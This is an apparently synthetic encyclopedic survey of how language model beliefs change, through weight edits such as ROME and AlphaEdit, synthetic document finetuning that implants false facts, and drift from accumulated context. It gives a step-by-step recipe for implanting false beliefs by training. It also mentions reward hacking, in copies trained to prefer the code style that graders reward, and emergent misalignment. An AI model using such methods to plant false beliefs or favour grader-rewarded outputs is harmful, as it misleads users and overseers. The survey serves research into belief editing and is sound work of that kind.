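# Deliberate and incidental change of beliefs in language models

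## What it means for a language model's beliefs to change

A large language model is a program that continues text. It computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word) from the text so far, picks a likely one, adds it to the text and repeats. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude work this way, and so do AI agents, where some of the output triggers actions such as searching the web or editing a file.

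When asked how hot the oven should be for a cake, a language model will usually say 350°F. Researchers often call such a regularity a belief, and it can change in two ways. Someone can alter the model itself, usually on purpose, so that it answers 450°F to everybody. Or the answer can shift during use as conversation, documents and stored notes accumulate, without anyone intending it. "Belief" here means only what a model's answers, actions or internal states imply it takes to be true or right. This does not imply that the model is conscious, and some philosophers and computer scientists think even this limited meaning attributes too much to the models.

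### Weights, context and instances

A model's output depends on its weights and its context. The weights are numbers set by training, and a large model has billions of them. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) describes two phases of training. In pre-training, the model predicts how a passage continues, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to give the actual next words a slightly higher probability. Fine-tuning then adjusts the same weights until the output reads like helpful conversation. After that, the weights don't change until someone trains the model again, and every copy of the model uses the same weights.

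Anthropic's guide *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines the context as the set of tokens given to a model when it produces output. The user types only some of these tokens. The system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, comes first. In Anthropic's *Explore the context window*, a simulated session with the company's coding agent, the system prompt takes up 4,200 tokens and the user never sees it. Persistent memory comes next. In the same simulation, it consists of notes that Claude, Anthropic's model, wrote to itself in earlier sessions. According to Anthropic, the software loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of these notes, whichever limit it reaches first. The conversation follows, along with any documents the model opens and whatever its tools return.

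A model's context has limited room, so developers use compaction. When a conversation nears a set size, the model writes a summary, the software drops everything before it, and the session continues from the summary alone. The default size is 150,000 tokens in the version described in Anthropic's *Compaction*. Under the default instruction, the model should include anything that would help the work continue, such as the state of the task and what it has learned.

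None of this changes the weights. Context affects the output through attention. For each token it processes, the model stores vectors (lists of numbers) that later predictions can use. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, count 64,000 links from stored vectors to a single prediction in Llama 3 70B, an openly available model, after 100 tokens of text. The same weights can therefore produce very different output in different contexts.

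An instance is a model together with a particular context. A popular model runs as many instances at once, all with the same weights but each with its own conversation. Training changes the model, and therefore every future instance. A conversation changes only its own instance, and the change disappears when the conversation ends unless a memory file preserves some of it.

### Three measures of a belief, and why they disagree

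The simplest way to find out what a model believes is to ask it. The reply is its stated belief. Researchers can also give the model a task and infer the belief from what it does, as when it writes code for an oven and sets the temperature to 350°F. A third method is to use a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts whether the model represents a sentence as true from its internal activations while it processes that sentence.

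The three measures often disagree. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) had four smaller models, including GPT-5-mini, choose between pairs of options, such as two drugs, that differed on four graded attributes, and name the attribute that mattered most. A simple statistical model fitted to each language model's earlier choices predicted its new choices 80.4% of the time. But the attribute the language model named matched the one the statistical model identified as most important only about 61% of the time. Part of the mismatch may come from the statistical model, which Freedman and Toni treat as a reconstruction rather than ground truth. Still, the language models' stated reasons were a poor guide to the pattern in their choices.

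A similar gap exists between the values models endorse and the values they express through their choices in concrete scenarios. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) reports only weak agreement between the two across ten frontier models. The study's 47 human participants showed the same gap, so having it can hardly mean that a system has no values.

Training is one likely cause of a mismatch between what a model says about itself and how it behaves. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), which studies personality traits rather than facts, suggests that fine-tuning shapes how a model describes itself without making its behaviour match. Its results are also a reason for caution about using a second model to measure belief, as many researchers do. On one trait close to helpfulness, self-reports correlated at 0.53 with AI judges' ratings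 but at only 0.18 with human ratings of the same samples.

A model can also hold accurate information and make little use of it. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) describes games in which a model had a good internal estimate of the hidden situation when it acted, but did not fully use that estimate. This happened even when the model had already stated its estimate.

Probes also have a weakness, since they may pick up something that merely coincides with truth. Herrmann and Levinstein retested earlier researchers' probes with negated sentences added, such as "Paris is not the capital of France". Accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40 and 60%, about the level of guessing. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore set four conditions, each a matter of degree, for calling an internal state belief-like. It should be accurate on facts the model should have learned, and coherent, so that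 a sentence and its negation are not both represented as true. It should also be uniform, taking the same form across subjects, and the model should use it to produce its output.

### Two routes of change, and two distinctions

Let *x* be a question and *y* an answer, and write p(y | x) for the probability that the model gives that answer. Training or editing replaces the weights, call them θ, with new weights θ′:

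p(y | x; θ) → p(y | x; θ′)

The other route leaves θ alone and adds a context *c*. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, define a belief shift in this sense as

p(y | x, ∅) → p(y | x, c)

where ∅ stands for no accumulated context. They write the same formula with an action *a* in place of *y*, for choices that imply a stance. Both formulas describe outward behaviour. Geng and colleagues note that a model's internal state may differ from its answers and from its actions, and they leave that question to others.

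A language model's beliefs can change through its weights or its context, and each kind of change is sometimes deliberate and sometimes accidental.

| | Change in the weights | Change in the context |
|---|---|---|
| Someone aimed at it | An edited fact: researchers train a model to treat 450°F as the normal temperature for cakes | Persuasion: a user argues with a model until it changes its answer |
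| Nobody aimed at it | A side effect of training: a model trained to write insecure code turns malicious on unrelated subjects | Drift from reading: a model's political answers shift after it has worked through a long book |

The insecure-code case is called emergent misalignment. Beckmann and Butlin describe it as narrow training that pushes a model into a broadly "evil" persona. A single training run can also produce both an intended and an unintended change. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted false facts by training and found that, without precautions, the model brought up the new fact when answering unrelated questions.

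If a model's position shifts after it reads a political book, the shift is incidental when the book was given to the model as material for a task and not to change its position. This is true even though the book's author meant to persuade readers. In an experiment, the researchers choose the book, so they set up the conditions for incidental drift rather than observing it in ordinary use.

Existing experiments directly compare few of the ways a model's beliefs can change. Slocum and colleagues compared training with prompting, both deliberate, while Geng and colleagues compared persuasion with reading, both of which worked through context. The wider debate is mainly about how edited facts compare with drift from reading, which differ both in whether the change is deliberate and in whether it happens in the weights or in context. If edited facts turn out to be more stable, the reason could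 be that they are stored in the weights, or that someone worked hard to make them stick.

### One belief by both routes

The cake temperature was one of the facts that Slocum and colleagues implanted. To change the belief through the weights, they used synthetic document finetuning. They had a model generate papers, news articles, textbooks and other documents from an imaginary world in which cakes bake at 450°F, then trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 of these mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. They also tried editing the weights directly to replace 350°F with 450°F in the model's association with cake baking. To change the belief through the context, they had another model, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, write 20 system prompts, each as convincing as possible, and kept the best.

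They then tested whether the belief affected answers to questions that did not mention it. The tasks included writing code for a smart oven, describing heat safety in a commercial bakery, and estimating what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. Across the 24 facts in the study, the model with the system prompt and the model trained on documents both tended to act on the false claim, while the direct edit mostly failed to carry over. An ordinary truth probe also classified most of the false claims as true in both the prompted and document-trained models. But when told to answer from common sense and first principles, the prompted model often went back to the real fact, while the document-trained model mostly did not. In one transcript, a second model trained in the same way, Qwen3-32B, mentions in its reasoning that 350°F is the common advice but still settles on 450°F.

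A belief can also change incidentally. Suppose a user works with a model on the manuals of a bakery whose ovens run cold, so every cake recipe gives 450°F. The user is not trying to teach the model about cakes. If the model's next cake recipe gives 450°F, p(y | x, c) has changed without any change to the weights. That temperature would suit the bakery but be too hot for a normal oven. In a new conversation, the model would give 350°F again. But compaction could keep the temperature and drop the explanation about the ovens, and a memory file could then carry the temperature into later sessions with nothing to show that it applies only to the bakery.

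### Does "belief" predict anything?

Interpretationists in philosophy hold that a system has beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it has them and is rational. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) test how well this assumption predicts the actions of nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra.

The study used three domains, each with a yes-or-no unknown: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a certain player in the party game Werewolf is secretly a werewolf, and whether the first of two conditions in a social science experiment will give the higher average result. Every model answered 16 prompts for each of 500 cases per domain. Three prompts asked how likely a yes was, as a number, a range or a verbal rating, and the other 13 asked for a decision. Some of the decisions were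 equivalent. For example, one prompt said to screen the patient if the probability of disease was at least 20%, and another offered a bet that wins four points if the patient is ill and loses one otherwise. The bet breaks even at 20%, so a model's answers to both prompts should change at the same degree of belief.

The hypothesis is that a single hidden number *z*, between 0 and 1, lies behind all 16 answers to a case. For each decision *j* the main specification is

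logit Pr(a_j = 1 | z) = α_j + β_j · logit(z), with β_j > 0

where logit(z) is the logarithm of the odds, ln(z / (1 − z)). The condition on β_j means that a stronger belief can only make a "yes" more likely. Some such restriction is essential, because a single number with no rules attached could encode any behaviour at all, and a good fit would then prove nothing. Smolin and Wilder estimated the constants on one set of cases. On new cases they inferred *z* from the three likelihood answers and predicted the decisions, then did the reverse.

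For the most capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly 80 to 95% of the time (chance is 50%) and explained 60 to 90% of the variance in the answers. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models, and accuracy broadly rose with general capability. Adding a second hidden number did not detectably improve the predictions. Weaker models also showed framing effects, often needing a higher degree of belief to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision. These effects were largely absent in the strongest models.

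For the best models, the numerical answer to "how likely is this?" had more than 90% of the predictive power of the full inference, which supports relying on stated beliefs in research. This need not conflict with Freedman and Toni's result, since a model may be good at reporting how likely something is but bad at explaining why it made a choice. However, the test covers only single decisions about binary questions, with no long session beforehand, so it offers no direct evidence on drift.

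Smolin and Wilder also asked whether the belief belongs to the model or to the instance. For 30 cases per domain, they had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 each write five separate pieces of reasoning about every case without naming a probability. They then sampled five independent answers to the numerical question from each piece. Differences between the pieces of reasoning typically accounted for about half of the variation in a model's answers to the same case. Evidence from a different branch still had some predictive value, so instances of one model do share a good deal. But part of the belief formed within the instance, from text the model had just produced. A before-and-after comparison therefore needs repeated samples, because two fresh instances can differ noticeably even when nobody has tried to change anything.

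### The case against model beliefs

Smolin and Wilder concede that a sceptic could accept all of these results and still deny that they are evidence of belief. A model that was consistently role-playing would pass the same test.

An older objection, made by the computer scientist Murray Shanahan in 2022, is that a bare language model does not really know anything, because at bottom it only predicts sequences. Herrmann and Levinstein answer that this confuses a system's goal with the means of reaching it. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, and they came to track the truth, at least in some domains, as a by-product. This shows that prediction and truth-tracking are compatible, but not that any given model tracks the truth, and Herrmann and Levinstein allow that models may have nothing that meets their four conditions. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) makes a similarly limited claim,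 that two common ways of debunking machine mentality are not decisive because they tend to assume their conclusion.

The behavioural evidence is also mixed. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) looked for commitments that a model would protect even when it could not answer an objection. They challenged eight models available in October 2025, and eight successors from February 2026, on matters such as the moon landings and 2 + 2 = 4. Their scripts used social pressure and general scepticism but offered no counter-evidence. Some models agreed with the false claim that Barcelona is the capital of Spain after agreeing that they and the user were friends and that friends trust each other. Newer models held out longer, but some lines of conversation still led to a retreat across the models and claims. Because one successful line is enough for this result, and suspending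 judgement counts as giving way, it does not show how often a model would yield in ordinary use. It does make it harder to think of these commitments as fixed points around which a model's other beliefs are organised.

Whether a conversation can change a belief depends on who, or what, would hold it. The philosopher David Chalmers argues against treating the model as the individual, partly because models do not change over a conversation, whereas instances do. On that view, a conversation can change beliefs, while training changes what later instances start with. Jonathan Birch, also a philosopher, rejects the instance as well. He argues that only the transcript and the same weights connect one step of a conversation to the next, which is too little for an individual to persist, and he calls the apparent conversation partner an illusion. If he is right, context never changes a belief, because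 nothing that held the old belief remains to hold the new one. Beckmann and Butlin reply that attention carries forward far more than the transcript preserves, as their figure of 64,000 links is meant to show. The figure does show that much information passes from earlier text to later text. But whether any of it amounts to taking something to be true depends on what the stored vectors represent, and we cannot learn that by counting them.

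## The view that training is what changes a model's beliefs

If beliefs belong to the model and not to an instance, only a change in the weights can alter them. A prompt or a conversation may affect what the model says for a while, but on this view the model keeps the old belief and expresses it again when asked the right question.

The best evidence for this view comes from the earlier cake temperature example. When challenged, a prompted model often goes back to 350°F, while a document-trained model usually keeps to 450°F and sometimes argues that the challenger is wrong.

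Slocum and colleagues, who ran this comparison in October 2025, claim less than the view requires. They conclude that prompts and direct edits to the weights fail to implant knowledge deeply, while training on synthetic documents often succeeds, unless the claim contradicts basic facts about the world. At one point they do infer that the prompted model's underlying belief never changed, because the model retreated from the claim. But they used each prompt to try to plant a single falsehood, and they did not test the effects that build up over a long session.

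Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, found a similar contrast in Qwen3-8B, a small open model. When the ordinary model went along with a false fact in its prompt, its answer or reasoning almost always mentioned that the fact came from the prompt. After training on documents about the fact, copies of the model stated it as their own knowledge.

Developers already use trained-in facts to study how models behave. OpenAI trained one copy of a model on documents saying that automated graders reward one way of writing a loop in code while European law requires another. It trained a second copy on documents with the two styles swapped. Because the copies differ only in the implanted facts, any difference in the code they write must come from those facts. In tests on successive stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 model, the copies increasingly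 used the style that their documents said graders reward. The method depends on implanted facts affecting behaviour, but OpenAI's comparison does not test whether the models would still accept those facts if challenged.

### Direct weight editing

Before using synthetic documents, researchers tried to change single facts in a model by rewriting the weights that store them. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) first looked for those weights in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights in total. GPT-2 XL passes text through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feedforward part, which transforms each token's vector separately.

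Meng and colleagues ran each prompt three times to find out which part of a model recalls a fact. In the first run, the model continues "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". In the second, they added noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", which tends to make the model answer incorrectly. In the third, they kept the noise but restored one internal state to its value from the first run, then measured how much this change alone helped the model recover the right answer.

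Across 1,000 factual statements, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. At that token, the feedforward parts accounted for up to 6.6 points and attention for only 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that the feedforward parts of the middle layers look up facts about a subject as the model reads its name.

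Their editing method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), treats one matrix *W* in such a layer as a store of keys and values. A key *k* is a vector that stands for a subject, and the product *Wk* is the value, a vector that carries what the model recalls about the subject. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME needs a key *k\** for the Space Needle and a new value *v\**. It computes the key by averaging the layer's activations over about 50 short texts that end with the name. It then searches for a value that makes the model answer "Paris", with a penalty for changing what kind of thing the model takes the Space Needle to be. Finally it replaces *W* with the matrix *Ŵ* that solves

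minimise ‖*ŴK* − *V*‖ subject to *Ŵk\** = *v\**

Here the columns of *K* and *V* are the keys and values already in the store. The constraint puts the new fact in, and the minimisation keeps the old values as close as possible to what they were. The solution is

*Ŵ* = *W* + Λ(*C*⁻¹*k\**)ᵀ, where Λ = (*v\** − *Wk\**) / ((*C*⁻¹*k\**)ᵀ*k\**)

and *C* = *KK*ᵀ. Nobody has a complete list of the keys in a trained model, so ROME estimates *C* from ordinary text. *Navigating the Dual Facets* (2024) gives the sample as 100,000 passages from Wikipedia.

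A two-dimensional example shows what the formula preserves. Let *W* and *C* both be the identity matrix, so that every key returns itself as its value. Suppose we want the key (1, 0) to return (1, 1). It currently returns (1, 0), so the value is off by (0, 1). The denominator is 1, so Λ = (0, 1). The update has rows (0, 0) and (1, 0), and the new matrix *Ŵ* has rows (1, 0) and (1, 1).

| Key | Value before the edit | Value after the edit |
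|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 2) |

The key (0, 1) is at right angles to the edited key, and its value stays the same. The key (1, 1) overlaps with the edited key, so its value changes unintentionally. In general, the value for any key *k* changes by Λ multiplied by (*C*⁻¹*k\**)ᵀ*k*. If two subjects have overlapping keys, an edit to one will usually disturb what the model recalls about the other. The estimate of *C* steers the disturbance away from directions that are common in the Wikipedia sample, but it cannot eliminate the disturbance.

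MEMIT, a follow-up to ROME that also appeared in 2022, made it possible to edit many facts in one batch. AlphaEdit, a more recent method by Fang and colleagues, changes what happens to the facts that should stay the same. Let *K*₀ hold the keys to protect. AlphaEdit builds a projection *P* for which *PK*₀ = 0, and multiplies the update Δ by it. Then

(*W* + Δ*P*)*K*₀ = *WK*₀

so the layer returns the same values for the protected keys as before. The set of directions that *P* lets through is called the null space of those keys.

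Suppose we protect the key (1, 1) in the two-dimensional case. The only update that preserves its output and still sends (1, 0) to its new value has rows (0, 0) and (1, −1). With this update, (1, 1) still returns (1, 1), but (0, 1), which ROME left unchanged, now returns (0, 0). If we protected both of these keys, no edit would be possible, because every other key in the plane is a combination of the two. Real layers have thousands of dimensions, and AlphaEdit allows changes in directions that the sample hardly uses, so an edit is usually possible. The protection still covers only the chosen keys. The formula also doesn't ensure that a model edited to place the Space Needle in Paris will stop recommending it to visitors to Seattle.

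Slocum and colleagues used AlphaEdit for the direct edits in their comparison, and it performed poorly throughout. It often implanted one aspect or consequence of a fact without producing a coherent belief. Part of the reason is that AlphaEdit links a short subject to a short object, while the study's claims were whole stories. The researchers had to split each story into single sentences and rewrite each sentence as a swap of one object for another. A sentence such as "The amendment passed by 52%-48%" gave the model no way to connect it with the rest of the story. Longer sentences were also a problem, because the vector that AlphaEdit uses as a key then represented the surrounding words as well as the subject. Using many more rewrites of each claim did not consistently improve the results.

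Training may also store facts in a different place than these edits do. *Dynamic Weight Grafting* (2025) finds that one route by which models recall facts learned in finetuning runs through attention and the feedforward parts of the final layers. ROME's evidence pointed to the middle layers. If both findings hold, an edit to the middle layers changes only some of the weights that training would have changed.

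### Synthetic document finetuning, step by step

Synthetic document finetuning (SDF) makes no assumption about where a fact is stored. It gives the model a large amount of text in which the claim is true, and leaves the training algorithm to find the weights. In the version that Slocum and colleagues used, the procedure has six steps:

1. Write a "universe context", a description several paragraphs long of a world in which the claim is true. It includes background, supporting reasons and likely consequences. Without these, a claim can leave too much open. If gravity weakened with the cube of distance, for example, a year might have a different length, or something else might keep it the same.
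2. Have a language model list types of document that might come from this world, and then ideas for particular documents of each type.
3. Have it write the documents, at about 500 tokens each.
4. Have it criticise and revise the drafts. One round of revision strengthened the resulting belief. A second round made no difference or weakened it slightly.
5. Put the same short tag at the start of every document, and mask the tag during training so that the model does not learn to produce it.
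6. Mix the documents with an equal number of ordinary web pages and finetune the model on the mixture.

Slocum and colleagues used LoRA, a common technique that leaves the model's original weights fixed and trains a much smaller set of numbers to add to them. The 40,000 documents come to about 20 million tokens. Generating them cost about $80 per claim with Claude Haiku 3.5, or $16 with GPT-4.1 Nano.

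Variety among the documents mattered a great deal. In one test, Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 but reduced the number of different prompts used to generate them, down to a single prompt that produced only paraphrases of the universe context. Models trained on the paraphrases did about as well on direct questions about the claim, but much worse on tasks that depended on it indirectly. Realism made little difference, but documents worked better when they stated the claim more clearly and agreed more closely with the universe context.

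This result has two possible explanations. Training on varied documents may lead the model to connect the claim with the rest of its knowledge, as Slocum and colleagues believe. Or the model may learn many of the consequences directly from the documents, since a large and varied collection about hot ovens will probably include some text on kitchen safety. These explanations are hard to tell apart without checking which consequences appeared in the training documents.

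Models began to adopt most claims after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, and more documents helped with the least plausible claims. One of these was a false claim about a programming comment that reads "ignore below". When Slocum and colleagues repeated 2,000 documents instead of using 40,000 different ones, the share of the model's open-ended answers that matched the claim fell from 80% to 50%.

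### How deep the implanted beliefs go

Slocum and colleagues define belief depth as the degree to which an implanted fact behaves like one learned in ordinary pre-training. They test whether the model uses the fact in related tasks, maintains it under scrutiny and argument, and represents it internally the same way it represents things it already knew. They applied these tests to 24 false claims, grouped into four classes by how strongly the claims should conflict with the model's existing knowledge.

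| Class of claim | Example | Result after training on documents |
|---|---|---|
| After the knowledge cutoff, too recent for the model's training data | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Mostly survived challenge, and a strict probe could not tell any of the claims from true ones |
| Before the cutoff, false but conceivable | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Mostly survived challenge, and the strict probe missed three out of five |
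| Subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Mostly survived challenge, but the strict probe detected the claims |
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often gave way under scrutiny, and the strict probe detected the claims |

The results for recent events are weaker evidence than they seem, because even the untrained model tended to find the false versions of those events plausible. Slocum and colleagues chose surprising real events, such as the fall of the Assad regime in Syria, and in the false versions these events did not happen.

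Prompting and SDF both did well on the related tasks, which included Fermi estimates, rough calculations based on several assumptions. Some effects extended to distantly related questions. For example, a model trained on the inverse cube law gave different estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. Another model, Claude 4 Sonnet, judged whether each answer fitted the false claim or the truth. The researchers left out answers that did not clearly fit either, so the reported rates cover only answers that took a clear position.

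Prompted and document-trained models responded differently when challenged. Prompted models returned to the real facts when they were told that someone had just finetuned them on something false and were asked to answer "according to what you actually believe, not what you were taught". In another test, Claude 4 Sonnet spent four turns pointing out contradictions and trying to talk the model out of the false claim. Prompted models often abandoned the claim, while document-trained models mostly maintained it and cited supporting details from the universe context. In a third test, the researchers showed the model a text that assumed the false claim and asked what was wrong with it. Document-trained models usually missed the error, except when the claim was among the least plausible.

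A prompted model that abandons a claim when challenged may still have believed it, just as a person who gives up an opinion during an argument may well have held it beforehand. The challenge is also part of the context, and it includes an instruction to disregard what the model has learned. A prompted model that follows this instruction still has 350°F in its weights. Training has made that answer much less likely in the document-trained model, so the same instruction is less likely to bring it back. The test is good evidence about which change lasts longer, but it does not settle what the prompted model took to be true before the challenge.

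Another experiment by Slocum and colleagues is evidence against the idea that document-trained models are only pretending. They told an ordinary model to pretend that the false universe was real. It gave the expected answers to direct questions but did poorly when they also told it to examine its reasoning. A document-trained model kept its answers in the same situation. They also filled a model's context with 20 earlier exchanges, eight of which asserted the false claim. This still did worse than SDF, especially on egregious claims. It was the study's closest test of accumulated context, but all eight exchanges were written to support the claim.

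Longer reasoning had almost no effect on the trained beliefs. Slocum and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, on six claims, two from each class except recent events. They told the model to look for contradictions with other facts it knew, and they lengthened its reasoning in four ways, such as asking for up to 30 steps or forcing it to use an exact number of tokens. None of these methods consistently weakened the beliefs. Beyond about 1,200 tokens, the model only repeated itself.

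The result may reflect how the model reasons as much as what it believes. Once the model settled on an answer early in its reasoning, true or false, it rarely changed that answer. Slocum and colleagues suggest that current training gives models little incentive to question deeply held beliefs. A model better at checking its own assumptions might be harder to fool.

Since an ordinary truth probe had not distinguished SDF from prompting, Slocum and colleagues built a stricter one. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in one copy of the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, and also used 20 true facts they had not implanted. They trained probes to separate true from false on all but one subject, and tested them on the subject left out. These probes identified most of the implanted falsehoods, regardless of the implanting method. The exceptions were the more plausible SDF claims in the table.

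A model may still believe a claim that a probe can pick out. Slocum and colleagues found that the strict probe was responding to signs of truth and falsity, but also to signs of hypothetical situations and of how normal a text seemed. The synthetic documents used words expressing surprise much more often than ordinary web text does, and the probe may have been detecting this difference.

How strongly a model adopted a false claim depended heavily on what it had learned before. Slocum and colleagues measured how probable the untrained model found each false answer, and this figure accounted for roughly 60% of the variation between claims on most tests. Among models with 1 billion to 72 billion weights, larger ones adopted the false claims at least as strongly as smaller ones. The same was true of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 series, which the researchers trained on invented conversations because OpenAI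 offered no way to train it on plain documents. Those models are well over a year old, and a newer one with better reasoning or more knowledge of SDF could respond differently.

Even the most successfully implanted beliefs were sometimes inconsistent. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but correctly called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. So whether a model expresses an implanted belief can depend on the question, which is the weakness usually attributed to prompting.

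All of these claims were separate statements of fact, and values and character traits may behave differently. *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes an attempt to give traits to Google's Gemini 3 Flash with similar documents. The attempt also used finetuning on conversations, which the paper credits with a robust effect, so it offers limited evidence about what documents can do alone.

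### What else changes when someone edits a belief

The main objection to drawing a sharp line between training and drift is that a deliberate edit also changes things nobody intended to change, and can leave unchanged things that ought to change with it. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, argue that it is often unclear what the correct result would be. Suppose we edit a model to believe that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots. Both could be American, both Canadian, or both from somewhere else. The edit is consistent with all three, so we have no agreed answer to check the model's other beliefs against. Hardly anyone could list the consequences of an edit such as "the moon is made of cheese".

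Hase and colleagues also doubt that ordinary training methods amount to revising a belief. During pre-training, a model learns to predict text from a fixed collection, which never requires it to take in a new fact and adjust everything that depends on it. Editing the model with a few more steps of the same kind of training may not use any such ability. They also cite some contrary evidence from experiments in which models learned more from sources that had proved informative.

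SDF partly solves the first problem, because the universe context spells out many of the consequences. It does less to solve the second. Slocum and colleagues rewrote their documents to attribute the claims to well-known experts and institutions, to invented ones, or to nobody in particular. None of these changes clearly affected how firmly the model believed the claims. Its belief seems to have depended on how often and how consistently the text asserted a claim, and little on who made it.

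Hase and colleagues built a small world in which the right answer was known exactly, to measure how far edits fall short. They took people, places and relations from the database Wikidata and added dependencies between them, so that someone who studied at a school of architecture, for instance, was likely to be an architect. They trained a language model from scratch on sentences about this world and fitted a Bayesian model to the same sentences. The Bayesian model calculates how much each new fact should change every related probability. After editing where someone had studied, they could compare the two models' probabilities for that person's occupation. The language model's probabilities consistently differed from the Bayesian ones, and edits carried over poorly to related beliefs. The experiment used edits to single sentences in a simplified setting, and SDF's varied documents might do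 better on the same test.

Edits can also affect answers to questions that aren't about the edited claim. Slocum and colleagues trained a model to believe that Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, had produced excellent trial results and won unanimous approval. When asked how American regulators usually assess drugs for rare neurological diseases, the model gave Relyvrio as an example. It even brought up the drug in an answer about careers in healthcare policy. Most of the training documents mention the claim early, so a general tendency to bring it up helps the model predict them.

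The web pages and the masked tag in the SDF procedure are meant to limit this effect. The pages reinforce that most text is about other subjects, and the tag lets the model learn that the subject comes up after the tag, not everywhere. Together they reduced unprompted mentions considerably, although the trained models still brought up the subject somewhat more often than the original. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports a matching bias in the model's internal activations. Using fewer synthetic documents or more unrelated text can reduce this bias, but it also affects how well the model learns the false fact.

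For some purposes, the remedies make a model use an implanted fact too rarely. *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning* (Højmark and Scheurer, 2026) describes the use of SDF at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. The models could often recall an implanted fact when asked but did not act on it during a task. For example, documents saying that European regulators prefer defensive programming might have no effect when the model had to reorganise TypeScript code. Writing documents about that exact situation helped. Højmark and Scheurer also stopped using the tag and, in some experiments, the web pages, so that the models would recall the fact more readily without being asked.

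Højmark and Scheurer's experience weakens the view that training settles what a model believes while context affects only what it says. The fact was in their models' weights, but whether it had any influence still depended on the task. Their experience also conflicts somewhat with the strong results that Slocum and colleagues got on practical tasks. The difference may come from the tasks or the models, since Højmark and Scheurer worked mainly with OpenAI's open models gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b.

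SDF can damage abilities unrelated to the claim. Some of Højmark and Scheurer's models answered normally but then failed to stop, continuing with random tokens or text that looked like another document. This happened in 2 to 10% of responses from gpt-oss-120b but almost never with Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. It is probably because the synthetic documents aren't formatted as conversations, so the model partly unlearns how to end its turn. In reply to a reader's question, the researchers also reported lower performance on two standard benchmarks, one for following instructions and one for general knowledge. Sutradhar and Roger found no measurable loss with Qwen3-8B on three benchmarks of knowledge, science and arithmetic, so the damage seems to vary with the model, the training recipe and the test.

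A less obvious side effect concerns the model's ability to tell real things from invented ones. Nutter and colleagues (2026) devised a test for this, which Sutradhar and Roger used on their own models. The test gives the model a prompt such as "Is Hogwarts real or fictional? It is" and measures the probability that the next word is "real". The score is the average probability for 24 real things minus the average for 24 fictional ones. A score of 1 means that the model separates them perfectly, and 0 means that it does not separate them at all. Some of the fictional names were famous, such as Hogwarts, and others were new to the model, such as the "Ondari River".

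Models trained by SDF on a single false fact lost much of this ability. Sutradhar and Roger's alternative preserved most of it by training one model on documents about many facts and supplying the relevant fact in the prompt. Ordinary SDF may do more harm because every document presents something false as established, with nothing to mark it as an exception. The alternative ties each claim to a label in the prompt, and its training data also includes true facts and ordinary instructions. The experiment does not show which of these differences matters.

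A model can apparently lose some of this general ability while keeping most of its particular beliefs. *What happens when you train models on false facts* used probes to track several groups of statements in the small Llama-3 8B before and after SDF. The model's beliefs about unrelated control statements stayed largely stable compared with the other groups. Together, the two results suggest that testing a few unrelated facts is a poor way to check for side effects, because a model could pass and still be more willing to accept an invented river as real.

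Because all instances share the same weights, side effects like these would appear in every later conversation, including ones where the implanted claim never comes up. One possible remedy, called grafting, is to train an earlier version of the model and then add the resulting change in weights to the finished chat model. *Graft organisms*, a collection of models trained this way, reports mixed results for implanted values and habits. In a model with 7 billion weights, training a version from the end of the first stage of pre-training had essentially no effect after the transfer. In a model with 32 billion, training a version from a later stage worked as well as training the chat model directly and preserved more of its abilities. Each result comes from a single training run, and none concerns a factual belief.

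## The view that accumulated context changes beliefs too

People who use a chatbot deal only with its answers and actions, which can depend on everything the model has read in the session so far. On this view, if the answers and actions change, the belief has changed in the only sense that matters to the user, even though the weights have not.

Geng and colleagues argued in November 2025 that accumulated context also changes a model's beliefs. They worry that a model's positions may change unnoticed as it is used for longer tasks. In AIhub's *The malleable mind* (2026), the study's first author, Jiayi Geng, adds that benchmarks typically reset the model between prompts, so they miss changes caused by what it has already read.

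### Three stages and four activities

The experiment has three stages. The researchers ask a model a question, have it do something that fills its context, and then ask the same question again. They used four activities:

- **Debate.** Two models start with opposing views and argue for ten rounds.
- **Persuasion.** One model spends ten rounds trying to change another's mind with a set technique, such as presenting facts, appealing to empathy or citing respected people.
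- **In-depth reading.** The model receives a text of up to 80,000 words and summarises the parts that capture its spirit.
- **Research.** An agent receives only the title of a text, searches the web and summarises what it finds.

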